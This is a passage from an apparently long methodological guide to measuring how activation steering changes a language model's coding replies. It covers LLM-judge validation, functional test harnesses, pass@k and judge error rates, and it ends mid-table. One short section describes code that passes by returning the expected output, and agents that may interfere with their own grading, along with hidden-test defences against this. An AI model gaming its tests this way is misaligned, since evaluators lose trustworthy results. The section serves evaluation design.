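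### Checking the judge against people

Researchers usually validate a judge by having people rate some of the same replies and measuring how closely the judge's ratings match theirs. It is useful to compare this with how closely the people's ratings match one another, because a judge cannot agree with two people when they rate a reply differently.

Four studies of steering checked their judges in different ways:

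- In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), 15 paid raters scored the quality of analogies in 90 replies without knowing which were steered. The study averaged their ratings for each reply before comparing them with the judge's.
- Xu and colleagues compared the judge's concept scores with human ones on 432 replies, but did not check its scores for instruction following or fluency in this way.
- In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), two of the paper's authors saw the judge's ratings of 100 replies and marked whether they agreed with each one.
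- Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, used no human raters for their check. They had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rescore the replies from one complete experiment that GPT-4o-mini had rated.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *From Geometry to Behavior* | Judge and the average of 15 people | Rank correlation 0.66 |
| Xu and colleagues | Judge and people, concept only | Rank correlation 0.86 |
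| *Steering Without Breaking* | People's verdicts on the judge's fluency ratings | 73% agreement |
| Ghasemi and colleagues | Two judges | Correlation 0.775 for traits, 0.860 for coherence |

#### Why the figures are not comparable

Averaging over raters raises a correlation even if the judge stays the same, because the raters' individual errors partly cancel out. Suppose that a judge's ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with those of any one person, that any two people's ratings also have a correlation of 0.5, and that the people make independent errors. The judge's correlation with the average of k raters would then be:

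0.5 × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.5))

For 15 raters, this gives 0.68, close to the 0.66 in *From Geometry to Behavior*. Comparing the same hypothetical judge with single raters would give only 0.5.

The correlation also depends on how much the replies differ. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, the same judge, using the same rubric, gave ratings that had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.81 on replies from a Qwen model and 0.50 on replies from a Llama model. Steering had little effect on the Llama model, so its replies were similar in quality and harder to rank. The breadth of the target matters too. Xu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.96 for the narrowest targets, such as a required string, and 0.81 for the broadest.

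People who see the judge's rating first may be inclined to accept it, which could have raised the 73% agreement in *Steering Without Breaking*. The two annotators gave the same verdict on a fluency rating in only 66% of cases. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.24, so chance alone would have produced about 55% agreement. Agreement with the judge was 55% for the middle score of 3 but at least 78% for the extreme scores. The study therefore treats fluency as a coarse signal.

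A judge's percentage agreement with people can also be misleadingly high when one answer is rare. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, used a judge to find needless refusals, partly on 250 prompts from XSTest. If a model refused only 5 of those prompts, a judge that never reported a refusal would agree with people on 98% of them but miss every refusal.

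Agreement between two judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because both judges may make the same mistake. If both wrongly treated a Python set as ordered, they would agree that reply D is correct. Still, the check by Ghasemi and colleagues shows that their main results don't depend on one judge. Both judges ranked the steering methods in the same order when the target was two or three traits at once. With a single trait, the top two methods, which had similar scores, swapped places.

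None of these figures shows how well a judge rates code, so a developer who measures a coding behaviour will probably have to label some replies by hand. The validation study in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* left out all code and maths concepts so that people could read the replies easily. The study was otherwise careful. Its raters saw exactly what each AxBench judge prompt contains, on three successive screens, and could not go back to an earlier screen.

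### What a correlation hides

A correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, so it does not change if the judge adds the same amount to every score. Suppose people give five replies scores of 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and a lenient judge adds 2 points to each. The correlation is perfect. But if a score of 5 or more counts as success, people accept two replies and the judge accepts four, so half of the judge's successes are false positives.

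*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found this kind of leniency in individual ratings. Its authors rated 1,200 replies from 0 to 2, using the judge's instructions and without knowing which method had produced each reply. On instruction following, they gave 176 replies a 1 where the judge gave a 2. Apart from this mismatch, they agreed with the judge on instruction following about as well as on the other criteria. In AxBench's formula, such an error raises a reply's total from 1.5 to 2 if its other scores are 2.

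For a yes/no verdict, the developer should report four counts: replies that both the judge and people accepted, replies that both rejected, replies that only the judge accepted, and replies that only people accepted. The developer can use these counts to calculate the judge's precision and recall, and later to correct the measured rate. The sample must include replies that the judge rejected, because otherwise it can't contain false negatives.

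The developer also needs separate counts for steered and unsteered replies. Suppose a judge accepts every reply like D, and such replies are rare without steering but common with it. The judge will then make few errors on the unsteered replies and many on the steered ones, and its ratings will show a large improvement partly because it accepted wrong code.

### Common errors and their remedies

The order of the criteria in a rubric can affect the ratings, because a judge that gives several scores in one answer produces each score from text that includes the earlier ones. Ghasemi and colleagues use their main prompt to collect all trait scores, their average and a coherence score in a single answer. A separate call for each criterion prevents one score from influencing another. For pairwise comparisons, the developer can present the two replies in both orders and count a win only if the same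 reply wins twice.

Ratings can also vary between runs. Wu and colleagues and Herbster and colleagues both ran their judges at a temperature of 1.0, a setting that leaves randomness in the choice of each token. A temperature of 0 makes the ratings more repeatable, but it may just repeat the same mistake. Averaging reduces the noise, and the developer can either rate each reply several times or rate more replies. With n replies and k ratings of each, the variance of the average is:

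(variance between replies + variance between ratings of the same reply / k) / n

If new replies are easy to generate, a fixed number of judge calls gives the most precise average when each reply is rated once (k = 1). Rating a small sample repeatedly is still useful for measuring how inconsistent the judge is. The developer should also record the exact version of the judge, because a provider may change or withdraw it.

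A judge may favour text from a related model. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote the training examples that contain each concept and later judged the replies, which might have helped methods that learn to imitate those examples. A second judge from another model family can reveal such a preference, as can comparing the average gap between the judge's ratings and human ratings for each model. Correlation with human ratings is not enough. *From Geometry to Behavior* used a Qwen judge, and its correlation with human ratings was highest on Qwen replies, but that correlation would have been the same if the judge had added a fixed bonus to every Qwen reply.

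Judges can rely on surface markers too. Ghasemi and colleagues print a reply about sustainable living from a model steered towards caution. The judge gave it 95 out of 100 for coherence and 8 out of 10 for caution, compared with 3 for the unsteered reply. Ten of its eleven recommendations contain "consider" or "be mindful", and one says "be mindful of energy usage when using electronics" twice in a row. The reply sounds cautious but hardly mentions any risks. A rubric can guard against this by stating which signs are not enough and requiring the judge to quote its evidence.

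Judges sometimes give high ratings to replies with no useful content. A developer can test for this by mixing known failures into the replies, such as an empty reply, a fluent answer to a different question and a code block full of prose. If any of these gets a high rating, the developer needs to change the rubric or the judge before using the ratings as evidence.

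## Functional tests that run what the model wrote

A functional test runs a line such as `list(set(items))` and compares the result with the correct one, whereas a judge must predict what the line does. Running the code gives the most direct evidence that it works, but only for the inputs the test includes. The program that prepares the code can also fail a good reply before any test begins.

### From reply to verdict

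Testing reply A on the list 3, 1, 3, 2 amounts to running this:

```python
items = [3, 1, 3, 2]
result = list(dict.fromkeys(items))
assert result == [3, 1, 2]
```

The model wrote only `list(dict.fromkeys(items))`. The test harness, which is the program that runs the tests, has to add everything else.

A functional test first extracts the code from the reply. Even when the code fences are correctly formatted, a reply may contain several blocks, such as an installation command, the example and the example's output. A harness that takes only the first or last block may then test the installation command or the output instead of the example. Joining all the blocks that parse as Python works for most replies, though a block that shows a mistake on purpose can stop the program before it reaches the correct version.

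Next, the harness supplies whatever the code needs. Reply A needs a list called `items`. Many good replies define their own sample list, which would overwrite the test input, so the harness must replace the value on that line. Other replies define a function without calling it, print the result, or change `items` in place. A harness that handles only one of these forms will fail the others even if their code works.

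Coding benchmarks often avoid the problem by telling the model which function to write. In a steering experiment, this instruction would also prompt the model to answer with code, which would raise the unsteered baseline and leave less for steering to change.

Missing imports need a rule too. Code that uses `OrderedDict` without importing it stops with an error. The developer can add imports from Python's standard library, as most programmers would automatically, or count the reply as broken. Either choice is reasonable if it applies equally to steered and unsteered replies.

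The harness then runs each program in a fresh process, inside a container with no access to the network or the developer's files, because model-written code can delete things by accident. The fresh process prevents a reply from passing only because an earlier reply left an import behind. A time limit of perhaps ten seconds ends loops that would never finish. Correct code can also time out on a busy machine, so the developer should count timeouts separately.

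Finally, the harness compares the result with the expected one. An exact comparison in Python treats the tuple `(3, 1, 2)` and the list `[3, 1, 2]` as different, and calculations with decimals need a tolerance.

Recording how far each program got helps. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* does this for the test cases that its steered model writes. For the coding behaviour, the three levels are that the code parses, runs, and does what the user asked. The phrase `sorting is not necessary` parses but raises an error when run, because no variable is called `sorting`. A block containing only a comment parses and runs but produces nothing. Reply D parses, runs and produces a list, and only the comparison shows that the list is wrong.

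### Running the six replies

The table shows the results for two test lists. The harness here also accepts unfenced code, provided that it is on its own line.

| Reply | Parses | Runs | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 3, 1, 3, 2 | Specified behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | pass | pass | **yes** |
| B | no code | – | – | – | no |
| C | no | – | – | – | no |
| D | yes | yes | pass | fail | no |
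| E | yes | yes | pass | pass | **yes** |
| F | yes | yes | pass | pass | no |

Reply D passes the first test by luck, because CPython, the standard implementation of Python, typically puts a set of a few small whole numbers in ascending order. If a developer tested only on 1, 2, 2, 3 and steering made replies like D more common, the results would wrongly show an increase in working code.

The test is also unreliable on lists of strings, because Python can order the strings in a set differently each time it starts. On the list "b", "a", "b", reply D passes in about half of the runs. Fixing Python's hash seed makes the verdict repeatable, but it may be wrong every time.

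Reply F passes any test of its code, because its fault is the four paragraphs of explanation around the code. The developer therefore has to combine the functional test with a check on the prose, such as the two-sentence limit. Together, the two checks accept only replies A and E, which none of the marker checks did.

Whether E passes depends on the extraction rule, as it did with the marker checks. E fails if the harness reads only fenced blocks and passes if it tries each line separately. If the harness uses the whole reply when there is no fence, E passes only if the reply contains only the code, since one ordinary sentence would cause a syntax error.

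A test harness that extracts code only from fenced blocks can reverse the result of an experiment. Suppose 40 of 100 unsteered replies contain working code, all of it fenced, and steering raises that number to 60, but 30 of the 60 have no fence. The measured number will fall from 40 to 30. To catch this error, the developer can count the replies in which the harness found no code and read some of them.

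### Success in one attempt or in several

A model may solve a problem in one attempt and fail in the next, so researchers usually generate several replies to each question. A common summary is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k replies passes all the tests. If c of n replies to a question pass, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that all fail. The fraction is therefore the probability of choosing only failures. If fewer than k replies failed, pass@k is 1. The reported figure is the average of pass@k over all questions.

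We can treat the six replies as six attempts at one question. Three of them (A, E and F) pass both tests, so pass@1 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. Of the 20 ways to choose three replies, only one (B, C and D) has no passing reply, so pass@3 is 1 − 1/20, or 95%.

Generating many more than k replies makes the estimate less noisy than generating exactly k and checking whether any passed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with 200 replies, of which 15 pass. Pass@1 is then 7.5% and pass@100 is almost 100%. (For pass@10 the guide prints 53.9%, but its formula gives 55.0%.)

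Studies of steering usually emphasise pass@1, which is c/n, the fraction of sampled replies that pass the tests. A person who asks a coding question normally gets one reply, and the specified behaviour is a property of one reply. With a larger k, a method can score well by producing varied replies that are mostly wrong.

*Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of k matters. The researchers gave CodeLlama 7B programming tasks and counted the replies that were both correct and secure. Placing a comment about security before the code lowered the success rate for one attempt from 19.0% to 13.1%, but raised the rate for ten attempts from 38.9% to 51.0%. Wendlinger and colleagues note that the ten-attempt rate is of little use to a programmer who needs an answer immediately and can't tell which of the ten is good.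 It would be relevant if the programmer had tests that could pick out the good one.

### Steering studies that tested the code

Three studies from 2026 tested code from steered models in different ways.

Wendlinger and colleagues built a difference-of-averages vector from pairs of vulnerable and corrected programs and added it to six models. The models then completed 91 programs in Python and C or C++. Unit tests, which are small programs that check one piece of code, showed whether each completion worked. Two static analysers, which look for known vulnerabilities without running the code, checked whether it was secure. The strictest score counts only completions that pass both the unit tests and the security check.

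In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) added one vector for security and another for correctness to selected attention heads, which are small components within a model's layers. They measured correctness mainly with a judge, but also ran unit tests for the three types of vulnerability that had them, with 51 tasks each.

In *CASS-RTL*, Akyash, Mashnoor and colleagues (2026) steered models towards writing correct hardware designs by intervening at selected attention heads. A design can be valid code and still describe a circuit that does the wrong thing, so they simulated each circuit to check its behaviour.

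| Study | Model | Test | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wendlinger and colleagues | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Unit tests | 80.3% | 84.4% |
| | | Unit tests and security | 52.8% | 60.3% |
| | CodeLlama 7B | Unit tests | 68.1% | 65.7% |
| | | Unit tests and security | 42.1% | 48.2% |
| Yan and Yao | Llama 3.1 8B | Unit tests, cross-site scripting | 86.3% | 78.4% |
| | | Unit tests, code injection | 43.1% | 51.0% |
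| | | Unit tests, unsafe deserialization | 62.7% | 88.2% |
| Akyash and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Simulation | 37.1% | 48.7% |
| | CodeLlama 7B | Simulation | 18.2% | 28.8% |

In the first study, the share of completions that worked and were secure rose for all six models, by 0.9 to 7.5 points, though the smallest gain is within the margin of error. Subtracting the vector lowered the share for four of the six, which supports the view that the vector's direction matters, and not just the fact that the model's activations were disturbed. The team chose the layer using separate multiple-choice questions, so the gains don't come from picking the layer that did best on the test tasks.

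The percentages from Yan and Yao correspond to changes from 44 to 40 tasks, from 22 to 26 and from 32 to 45. The first two changes are small enough to be chance. The main settings came from a search on the test tasks, but the third change is still convincing because a search on separate data selected the same setting for that vulnerability. Some of the study's percentages for a second model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, don't correspond to whole numbers out of 51, so a few replies are probably missing from the count.

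Akyash and colleagues also tested the models on a harder set of hardware problems, where CodeLlama rose from 3.8% to 5.1%. The percentages reported for that set are all consistent with a total of 78 problems, so this gain is probably a single problem. Qwen2.5-Coder rose from 10.2% to 16.6%, or about five problems.

#### Secure programs that do nothing

A security score can rise because the model has stopped writing useful code. When Wendlinger and colleagues put a comment about security at the start of StarCoder2's tasks, its security rate rose from the unmodified model's 61.3% to 81.7%, but the share of completions that passed the unit tests fell from 73.0% to 19.6%. The model had often written only more comments, which contain no vulnerabilities because they are not executed.

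The security rate made this worse by leaving out duplicates and programs that didn't compile. A developer would make the same mistake by reporting the share of extracted programs that work instead of the share of all replies. A steering setting that produces code in 10 replies out of 100, 9 of them correct, would then score 90% instead of 9%. When Yan and Yao steered with a single combined vector at high strength, the model produced empty replies, repeated tokens or text that wasn't code. Neither of their measures could score these replies reliably, but they are failures to show the specified behaviour.

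The same reply also has to be both correct and secure. Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, point out that most earlier work measured the two properties on separate datasets. Yan and Yao used the same tasks for both but multiplied the two rates. For one vulnerability, 72.9% of the unsteered replies were correct and 67.1% were secure, so the product is 48.9%. The true share of replies that were both could be anywhere from 40.0% to 67.1%, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

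*Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026), which steers models towards safer use of cryptography, avoids this by requiring both properties in each of its 6,000 outputs per model. However, its validity test only checks the code's structure and doesn't run it, so Reply D would pass such a test.

#### Repairs and new faults

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) counts the programs that steering fixed separately from those it broke. Steering towards correct code fixed 4.04% of the programs that had been wrong but broke 14.66% of those that had been right.

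The net effect therefore depends on how good the model already was. If p is the share of programs that were right before steering, the change in the pass rate is

4.04% × (1 − p) − 14.66% × p

This is zero when p is about 22%. If the two rates stayed the same, the steering would help a model that starts below 22% and harm one that starts above it. A model that got half its programs right would lose about 5 points.

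*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) found a similar asymmetry and suggests that the label "fails the tests" is too broad to be useful for steering. One failing program may need a different boundary condition and another a different algorithm, so a single direction averaged over many failures may contain neither repair. But almost any disturbance can break a working program. *SoK* (2026), a review of secure code generation, likewise concludes that interventions during generation can restore secure behaviour when the model is already close to a correct answer, but can also interfere with the program's intended function.

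### Functional tests beyond code

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) applies the same idea to other tasks. It tests whether a steered model can still complete its task, for example by making a useful tool call or solving a maths problem. The paper compares prompting with several kinds of activation steering on Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

#### The first decision and the follow-up

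In the tool-use test, the model receives a request and a list of tools. It should call a tool if it can, ask for any missing information, or explain that no tool fits. For example, if the user says "Adjust the sound level", the model should ask for the desired volume. When the user replies "The volume is 70", the model should call the volume tool with the value 70. The first score covers the initial decision. The follow-up score requires both the right decision and a valid call afterwards.

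| Qwen3-8B | First decision | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 32.00% | 13.00% |
| Prompting | 40.50% | 24.50% |
| PCA steering | 42.00% | 16.25% |

PCA steering uses the direction along which the activations of the training examples vary most. It beat prompting by 9 examples out of 600 on the first decision, but had 33 fewer successes out of 400 on the follow-up. A developer who evaluated only the first reply would have preferred the method that led to fewer completed requests.

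For these short exchanges, a program checked that the tool call was valid but didn't execute it. Cai and colleagues also ran 600 longer conversations in which the calls did take effect, for example by copying files in a simulated file system, and compared the outcome with the expected one. On Qwen3-8B, the differences were small, with the best steering method succeeding in 10.5% of these conversations, prompting in 9.5% and the unsteered model in 8.3%.

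#### Shorter reasoning, fewer right answers

Another test steers models towards shorter reasoning on 500 maths problems. Reasoning length is easy to measure, but shorter reasoning is useful only if the answer is still right.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Change in reasoning length | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 50.6% |
| Prompting | −29.6% | 47.2% |
| Linear-probe steering | −22.8% | 33.8% |
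| PCA steering | −3.0% | 49.0% |

Linear-probe steering uses the direction a simple classifier learned for telling long reasoning from short. It shortened the reasoning by more than a fifth, which would have looked like a clear success judged by length alone. But the model solved 84 fewer problems. Prompting shortened the reasoning more, and the model solved only 17 fewer problems. PCA steering kept the accuracy but barely changed the length.

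#### A rule first, then a judge

The benchmark also tests five format constraints: all lowercase, exactly one sentence, no commas, a question at the end, and the exact ending "Hope this helps!". The steered model receives only the user's question, so the vector has to make it follow the constraint. A program checks whether each reply meets the constraint. If it does, a Qwen3-8B judge sees the question and the reply and decides whether the reply is coherent and answers the question adequately. A reply succeeds only if it passes both the program's check and the judge's.

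This order reduces the number of judge calls, and replies that satisfy the constraint but ignore the question are still rejected. It would also work for the coding behaviour, where the functional test and the sentence limit would come first and a judge would assess only what they can't settle.

Prompting succeeded in 89.9% to 95.6% of cases on average, depending on the model, while the best activation method on each model succeeded in 28.0% to 39.3%. The comparison even favoured activation steering, because Cai and colleagues picked its best settings using the same 200 questions they used for the final score. For the fixed ending, every activation method scored 0% on every model.

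One of those methods steers the attention heads that best distinguish prompts with the instruction from prompts without it. For the fixed ending, 650 of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B separated the two groups perfectly on a small validation set, but steering with the selected heads never produced that ending. A vector can therefore have no effect on the replies even when it comes from activations that separate the two groups of examples perfectly.

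### Weak, wrong and missing tests

A pass rate depends on the tests as well as the code. *ACES* (2026), which studies how to pick the best of several generated programs, reports 84.15% for its method on the HumanEval benchmark and 74.39% on HumanEval+, a version with stricter tests. Some of the programs that passed the original tests were therefore wrong.

#### Planting bugs

A developer can look for weak tests by planting bugs in a correct program and checking that the tests notice. Here are five faulty ways to remove duplicates:

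| Planted bug | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 3, 1, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts the result | pass | fail |
| Keeps the last copy of each element instead of the first | pass | fail |
| Removes only neighbouring duplicates | pass | fail |
| Returns the list unchanged | fail | fail |
| Drops every element that occurs more than once | fail | fail |

The first list catches two of the five bugs and the second catches all five. The lists are the same length, so the difference comes only from the choice of numbers.

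*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) used a language model to write unit tests and kept those that a correct program passed. The study then made 27,958 altered versions of correct programs, and the tests rejected 25,880 of them, or 92.6%. The tests might catch a smaller share of a model's own mistakes, which may be harder to detect than planted ones.

#### Tests that reject good code

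Planted bugs can't show whether a test is too strict. A developer with thousands of coding questions will probably have a language model write the tests, and such tests often fail correct code that differs from the solution they were written for.

In *TestPrism*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write tests for 300 programming tasks without seeing the solutions. They then ran each task's tests on the original program, which lacked the requested change, and on five valid and five invalid solutions. By the usual standard, tests succeed if they fail the original program and pass one reference solution. The best agent, using Claude Fable 5.1, met this standard on 59.67% of tasks. When its tests also had to accept the other four valid solutions and reject all five invalid ones, the figure fell to 28.00%.

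Li and colleagues examined 286 failures from six agents. Half came from faulty checks, such as requiring a detail the task didn't specify. Another 34.6% came from behaviour the tests didn't cover, and 15.4% from errors in how the tests ran. Tests must also accept valid code, not just reject bad code. The agent using GLM 5.3 rejected 86.33% of invalid solutions, the highest rate of the six, but accepted only 50.33% of the valid alternatives and had the lowest joint score.

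Tests on established benchmarks have the same fault. When annotators reviewed a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, they flagged 38.3% for underspecified problem statements and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions (reported in Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026, *Multi-step SWE*).

For the question about duplicates, the developer could write several correct answers by hand and confirm that the tests accept them all. One might be a loop that tracks which elements have already appeared, and another `sorted(set(items), key=items.index)`, which uses a set but restores the original order. Tests that are too strict can bias a comparison as well as lower the scores. If steering makes the model use an unusual but correct solution more often, and the tests reject that solution, the steered model's score will drop even though its code is still correct.

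#### Passing without doing the task

A program can also pass by producing the expected result without solving the problem. If the only test input is the list 3, 1, 3, 2, code that always returns 3, 1, 2 will pass. The developer can prevent this by generating many random lists and comparing the program's output for each with a trusted solution's output.

A model that answers a single question without seeing the tests has little opportunity to do this. The risk is greater if developers train the model on the test results, or if it works as an agent that can run programs and change files. Zeng and colleagues, whose benchmark gives agents hours of work on one codebase, assume that the submitted code may interfere with its own grading. They keep most of the graded tests hidden and run them in a separate container, where the submitted code has limited privileges. Experienced engineers also check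 that nobody can pass a task without doing the work.

#### Questions without an expected output

Many coding questions have no single right output. A user may ask for a chart, a web page layout or a connection to a database that the test machine doesn't have. Sometimes the harness can test a property instead. If the user asks for a way to shuffle a list, the harness can check that the result contains the same elements as before, in any order. If the code needs a database, the developer can build a small substitute. Both approaches take work for each question. Even published benchmarks have gaps; two of the five vulnerability types that Yan and Yao studied came without unit tests.

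The developer can leave such questions out, but the measured rate then applies only to questions with testable answers. These tend to be about short, self-contained functions, where a model is probably more likely to give a short working example anyway. If the developer keeps the other questions, a person or a model has to assess the code by reading it.

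## Whether a judge can replace running the code

Suppose a user asks how to undo the last Git commit but keep the changes, and a steered model answers `git reset --soft HEAD~1`. To test this answer by running it, a developer needs a repository with at least two commits and a check that the changes survive. A judge can recognise the command without either. Many answers to coding questions are fragments like this that only run inside a larger project. A judge can also read the sentences around the code, such as a warning that the command assumes the user hasn't shared the commit yet.

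A judge may be unreliable because code with nearly the same text can behave very differently. `git reset --hard HEAD~1` differs from the right answer by one word, but it deletes the changes. A judge probably gets this case right because the command is well known. With less familiar code, it has to infer the behaviour from the text, and it can accept faulty code (a false acceptance) or reject working code (a false rejection).

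### Verdicts compared with test results

The older evidence is discouraging. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models' verdicts on 2,686 Java and Python functions with test results. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, accepted 50% of the faulty Java functions and rejected 28% of the correct ones. In Python, it accepted 35% of the faulty functions and rejected 54% of the correct ones.

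Missing context explains part of this. The researchers read a sample of the false acceptances and attributed 32% to code elements from the surrounding project that weren't in the judge's prompt. But the judges did no better on functions that needed only the standard library, so missing context wasn't their main weakness.

The judges also seemed to underrate human-written code. For each source of code, Crupi and colleagues subtracted the share of functions that passed the tests from the share that the judge accepted. In Java, the average difference across all eight judges was −0.37 for human-written functions and positive for every model's code. This contrast is partly due to the method, because the team kept only human-written functions that passed, which meant the human figure could not be above zero. Still, GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions, compared with 28%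 of all correct Java functions. Some of that gap may come from difficulty, since the human-written functions include solutions to problems that the models failed to solve.

Judges that reason at length before answering do better. In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 26 models 5,352 pairs of answers, one right and one wrong according to tests, and asked which was right. Guessing would score 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons first, averaged 82.1%, while most models that don't reason first scored below 60%. On writing code, Gemini scored 98.9% on the easy pairs and 62.2% on the hard ones, though "hard" here means pairs that strong judges often got wrong.

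To measure a steering rate, a judge must assess each reply on its own rather than choose between two. When Jiang and colleagues had ten of the models rate each answer separately from 1 to 5, the models gave the right and wrong answers the same score in 37% to 60% of pairs. The pairwise scores therefore overstate how well these judges would do in a steering experiment.

The most useful evidence comes from single verdicts. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave twelve models, acting as judges, 114 Verilog hardware designs, each in a correct and a faulty version. Simulation had established which version was correct, and most of the faults were real mistakes made by code-writing models. For each verdict, the judge saw the specification and one version.

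Eleven of the twelve judges accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty versions. The share of correct versions they wrongly rejected varied far more across the twelve, from 1.8% to 58.8%. In these wrong rejections, judges misapplied the rules of Verilog, added requirements that weren't in the specification, or treated legal but newer syntax as an error. Size and price didn't predict accuracy well. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, classified 97.4% of the versions correctly, compared with 83.8% for GPT-5.4.

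### What lopsided errors do to a steering rate

Let w be the share of replies whose code works, r the judge's false-rejection rate and a its false-acceptance rate. Then:

measured rate = (1 − r)·w + a·(1 − w)

If r and a are the same with and without steering, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by (1 − r − a). The table applies this formula, with error rates from Mahmud, to a hypothetical experiment in which steering raises the share of working code from 40% to 60%.

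| Judge | Working code rejected | Faulty code accepted | Measured, unsteered | Measured, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 41.4% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.2% | 0.0% | 34.7% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 3.5% | 30.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% | 17.6% | 25.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 26.3% | 39.3% | 45.8% |

As a judge, Llama 3.3 70B gets the unsteered rate almost exactly right because its false acceptances and false rejections nearly cancel out, but it measures a gain of only 6.5 points instead of 20. A judge can match the true rate on one set of replies and still be nearly useless for measuring a change. GPT-4.1 makes few false acceptances, but it also underestimates the gain, at about 8 points.

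These error rates come from hardware designs and may be quite different for short Python examples. The calculation also assumes that the judge errs equally often on both groups of replies. Suppose half of the code works with or without steering, but the steered replies omit an explanation that had helped the judge, so its false rejection rate rises from 5% to 25%. The measured rate falls by 10 points although the code is no worse.

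### Asking the judge for reasons and fixes

Asking a judge for more than a verdict can make it reject more working code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated an earlier study by Jin and Chen with six newer models and short Python and Java programs. The models rejected 10.6% of the correct programs when asked only for a verdict, 14.0% when also asked to explain it, and 16.0% when asked for an explanation and a fix. False acceptance hardly changed, at 1.0% for the verdict alone and 0.8% with an explanation and a fix.

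The increase was much larger in the original study, where average false rejection rose from 41.9% to 60.7%. With the same programs and scoring, the newer models' average rose from 14.9% to 20.3%. Better models are a likely reason for the difference, though the sampling settings and system prompts also changed.

Mahmud found that a judge can be more accurate when it gives its reason before its verdict. The standard prompt asked for the verdict and then a short reason. For the three models that benefited most, putting the reason first raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Asking them to trace the code step by step, but still give the verdict first, lowered it by 1 point. Asking them to trace the code and then give the verdict raised it by 13 points. A model that has already written "buggy" rarely changes its verdict, whatever its later reasoning shows.

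With both changes, GPT-4.1's false rejection rate fell from 58.8% to 19.3%, but its false acceptance rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. In the hypothetical experiment above, the measured gain would rise from about 8 points to about 14. Asking the same judge five times and taking the majority verdict didn't help, because all five verdicts agreed in more than 90% of cases, including many where they were wrong.

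The two studies are compatible because Mahmud's prompts always asked for a reason and varied where it appeared, while Farrag's varied how much the judge had to produce. Asking for a fix may also lead the judge to assume that something is broken. A developer who only needs a count should probably ask for reasoning and then a verdict, without a fix.

A judge's fixes are still useful to someone who reads the rejected replies. In Farrag's study, when the judges correctly rejected a faulty program, 93.1% of their fixes passed the tests.

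A judge that can run code doesn't necessarily test the program it is judging. Farrag also had a coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra review 300 Python programs, with permission to run code. The agent accepted none of the faulty programs but rejected 18.2% of the correct ones. It ran commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of those it ran only its own fix of the program, which doesn't show whether the original was broken.

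### When the test is wrong and the judge is right

All of these error rates are calculated against test results, which are sometimes wrong. Crupi and colleagues found that an empty function passed the tests for 9 of the 230 Java problems in their benchmark, and removed those problems. Otherwise, the comparison would have counted a judge's correct rejection of the empty function as a false rejection.

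Farrag found a more serious fault in the earlier study's released code. For one of the benchmarks, MBPP, the tests defined their checks inside a function that was never called. Every program that loaded therefore passed, including 252 labelled faulty in the benchmark. None of the 252 passed once the checks ran.

Even working tests can contain mistakes. In one MBPP task, the program has to find the smallest n for which n! is a multiple of a given number. The task's example gives 4 as the answer for 5, but 4! is 24, which isn't a multiple of 5. The reference solution makes similar errors, so a judge is right to reject it even if it passes the tests.

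Farrag looked for inputs that made supposedly correct programs fail, and found 79 faulty programs among the 424 that had passed the study's first label check. A systematic review of rejected programs exposed 39 of these faults, 29 of which at least one judge had already named. With corrected labels, the false rejection rate fell from 10.6% to 3.7% when judges gave only a verdict, and from 16.0% to 5.9% when they also gave an explanation and a fix. The corrected rates may be slightly too low, because the search concentrated on programs that a judge had rejected.

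Some of the faults appear only at extreme values, such as integers too large for Java's usual integer type. Whether a program with only this kind of fault is correct depends on the specification. If such programs count as correct, the two rates become 5.0% and 8.7%.

Tests can also fail good code, as they did with six of the original 120 designs in Mahmud's study. One of these copied its input to its output, and all twelve judges accepted it. It failed the test because of how the simulator handled the first instant of the run. The six designs accounted for half of all apparent false acceptances, so the study excluded them from its main results.

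A judge's objection is easiest to settle when it includes a specific input. The developer can then run the code on that input and compare the result with what the user asked for.

### Code that looks right

A judge's verdict can change when only the appearance of the code does. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took correct and incorrect solutions to programming problems and altered them without changing what they did. These are GPT-4o's results for Python:

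| Change to the program | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
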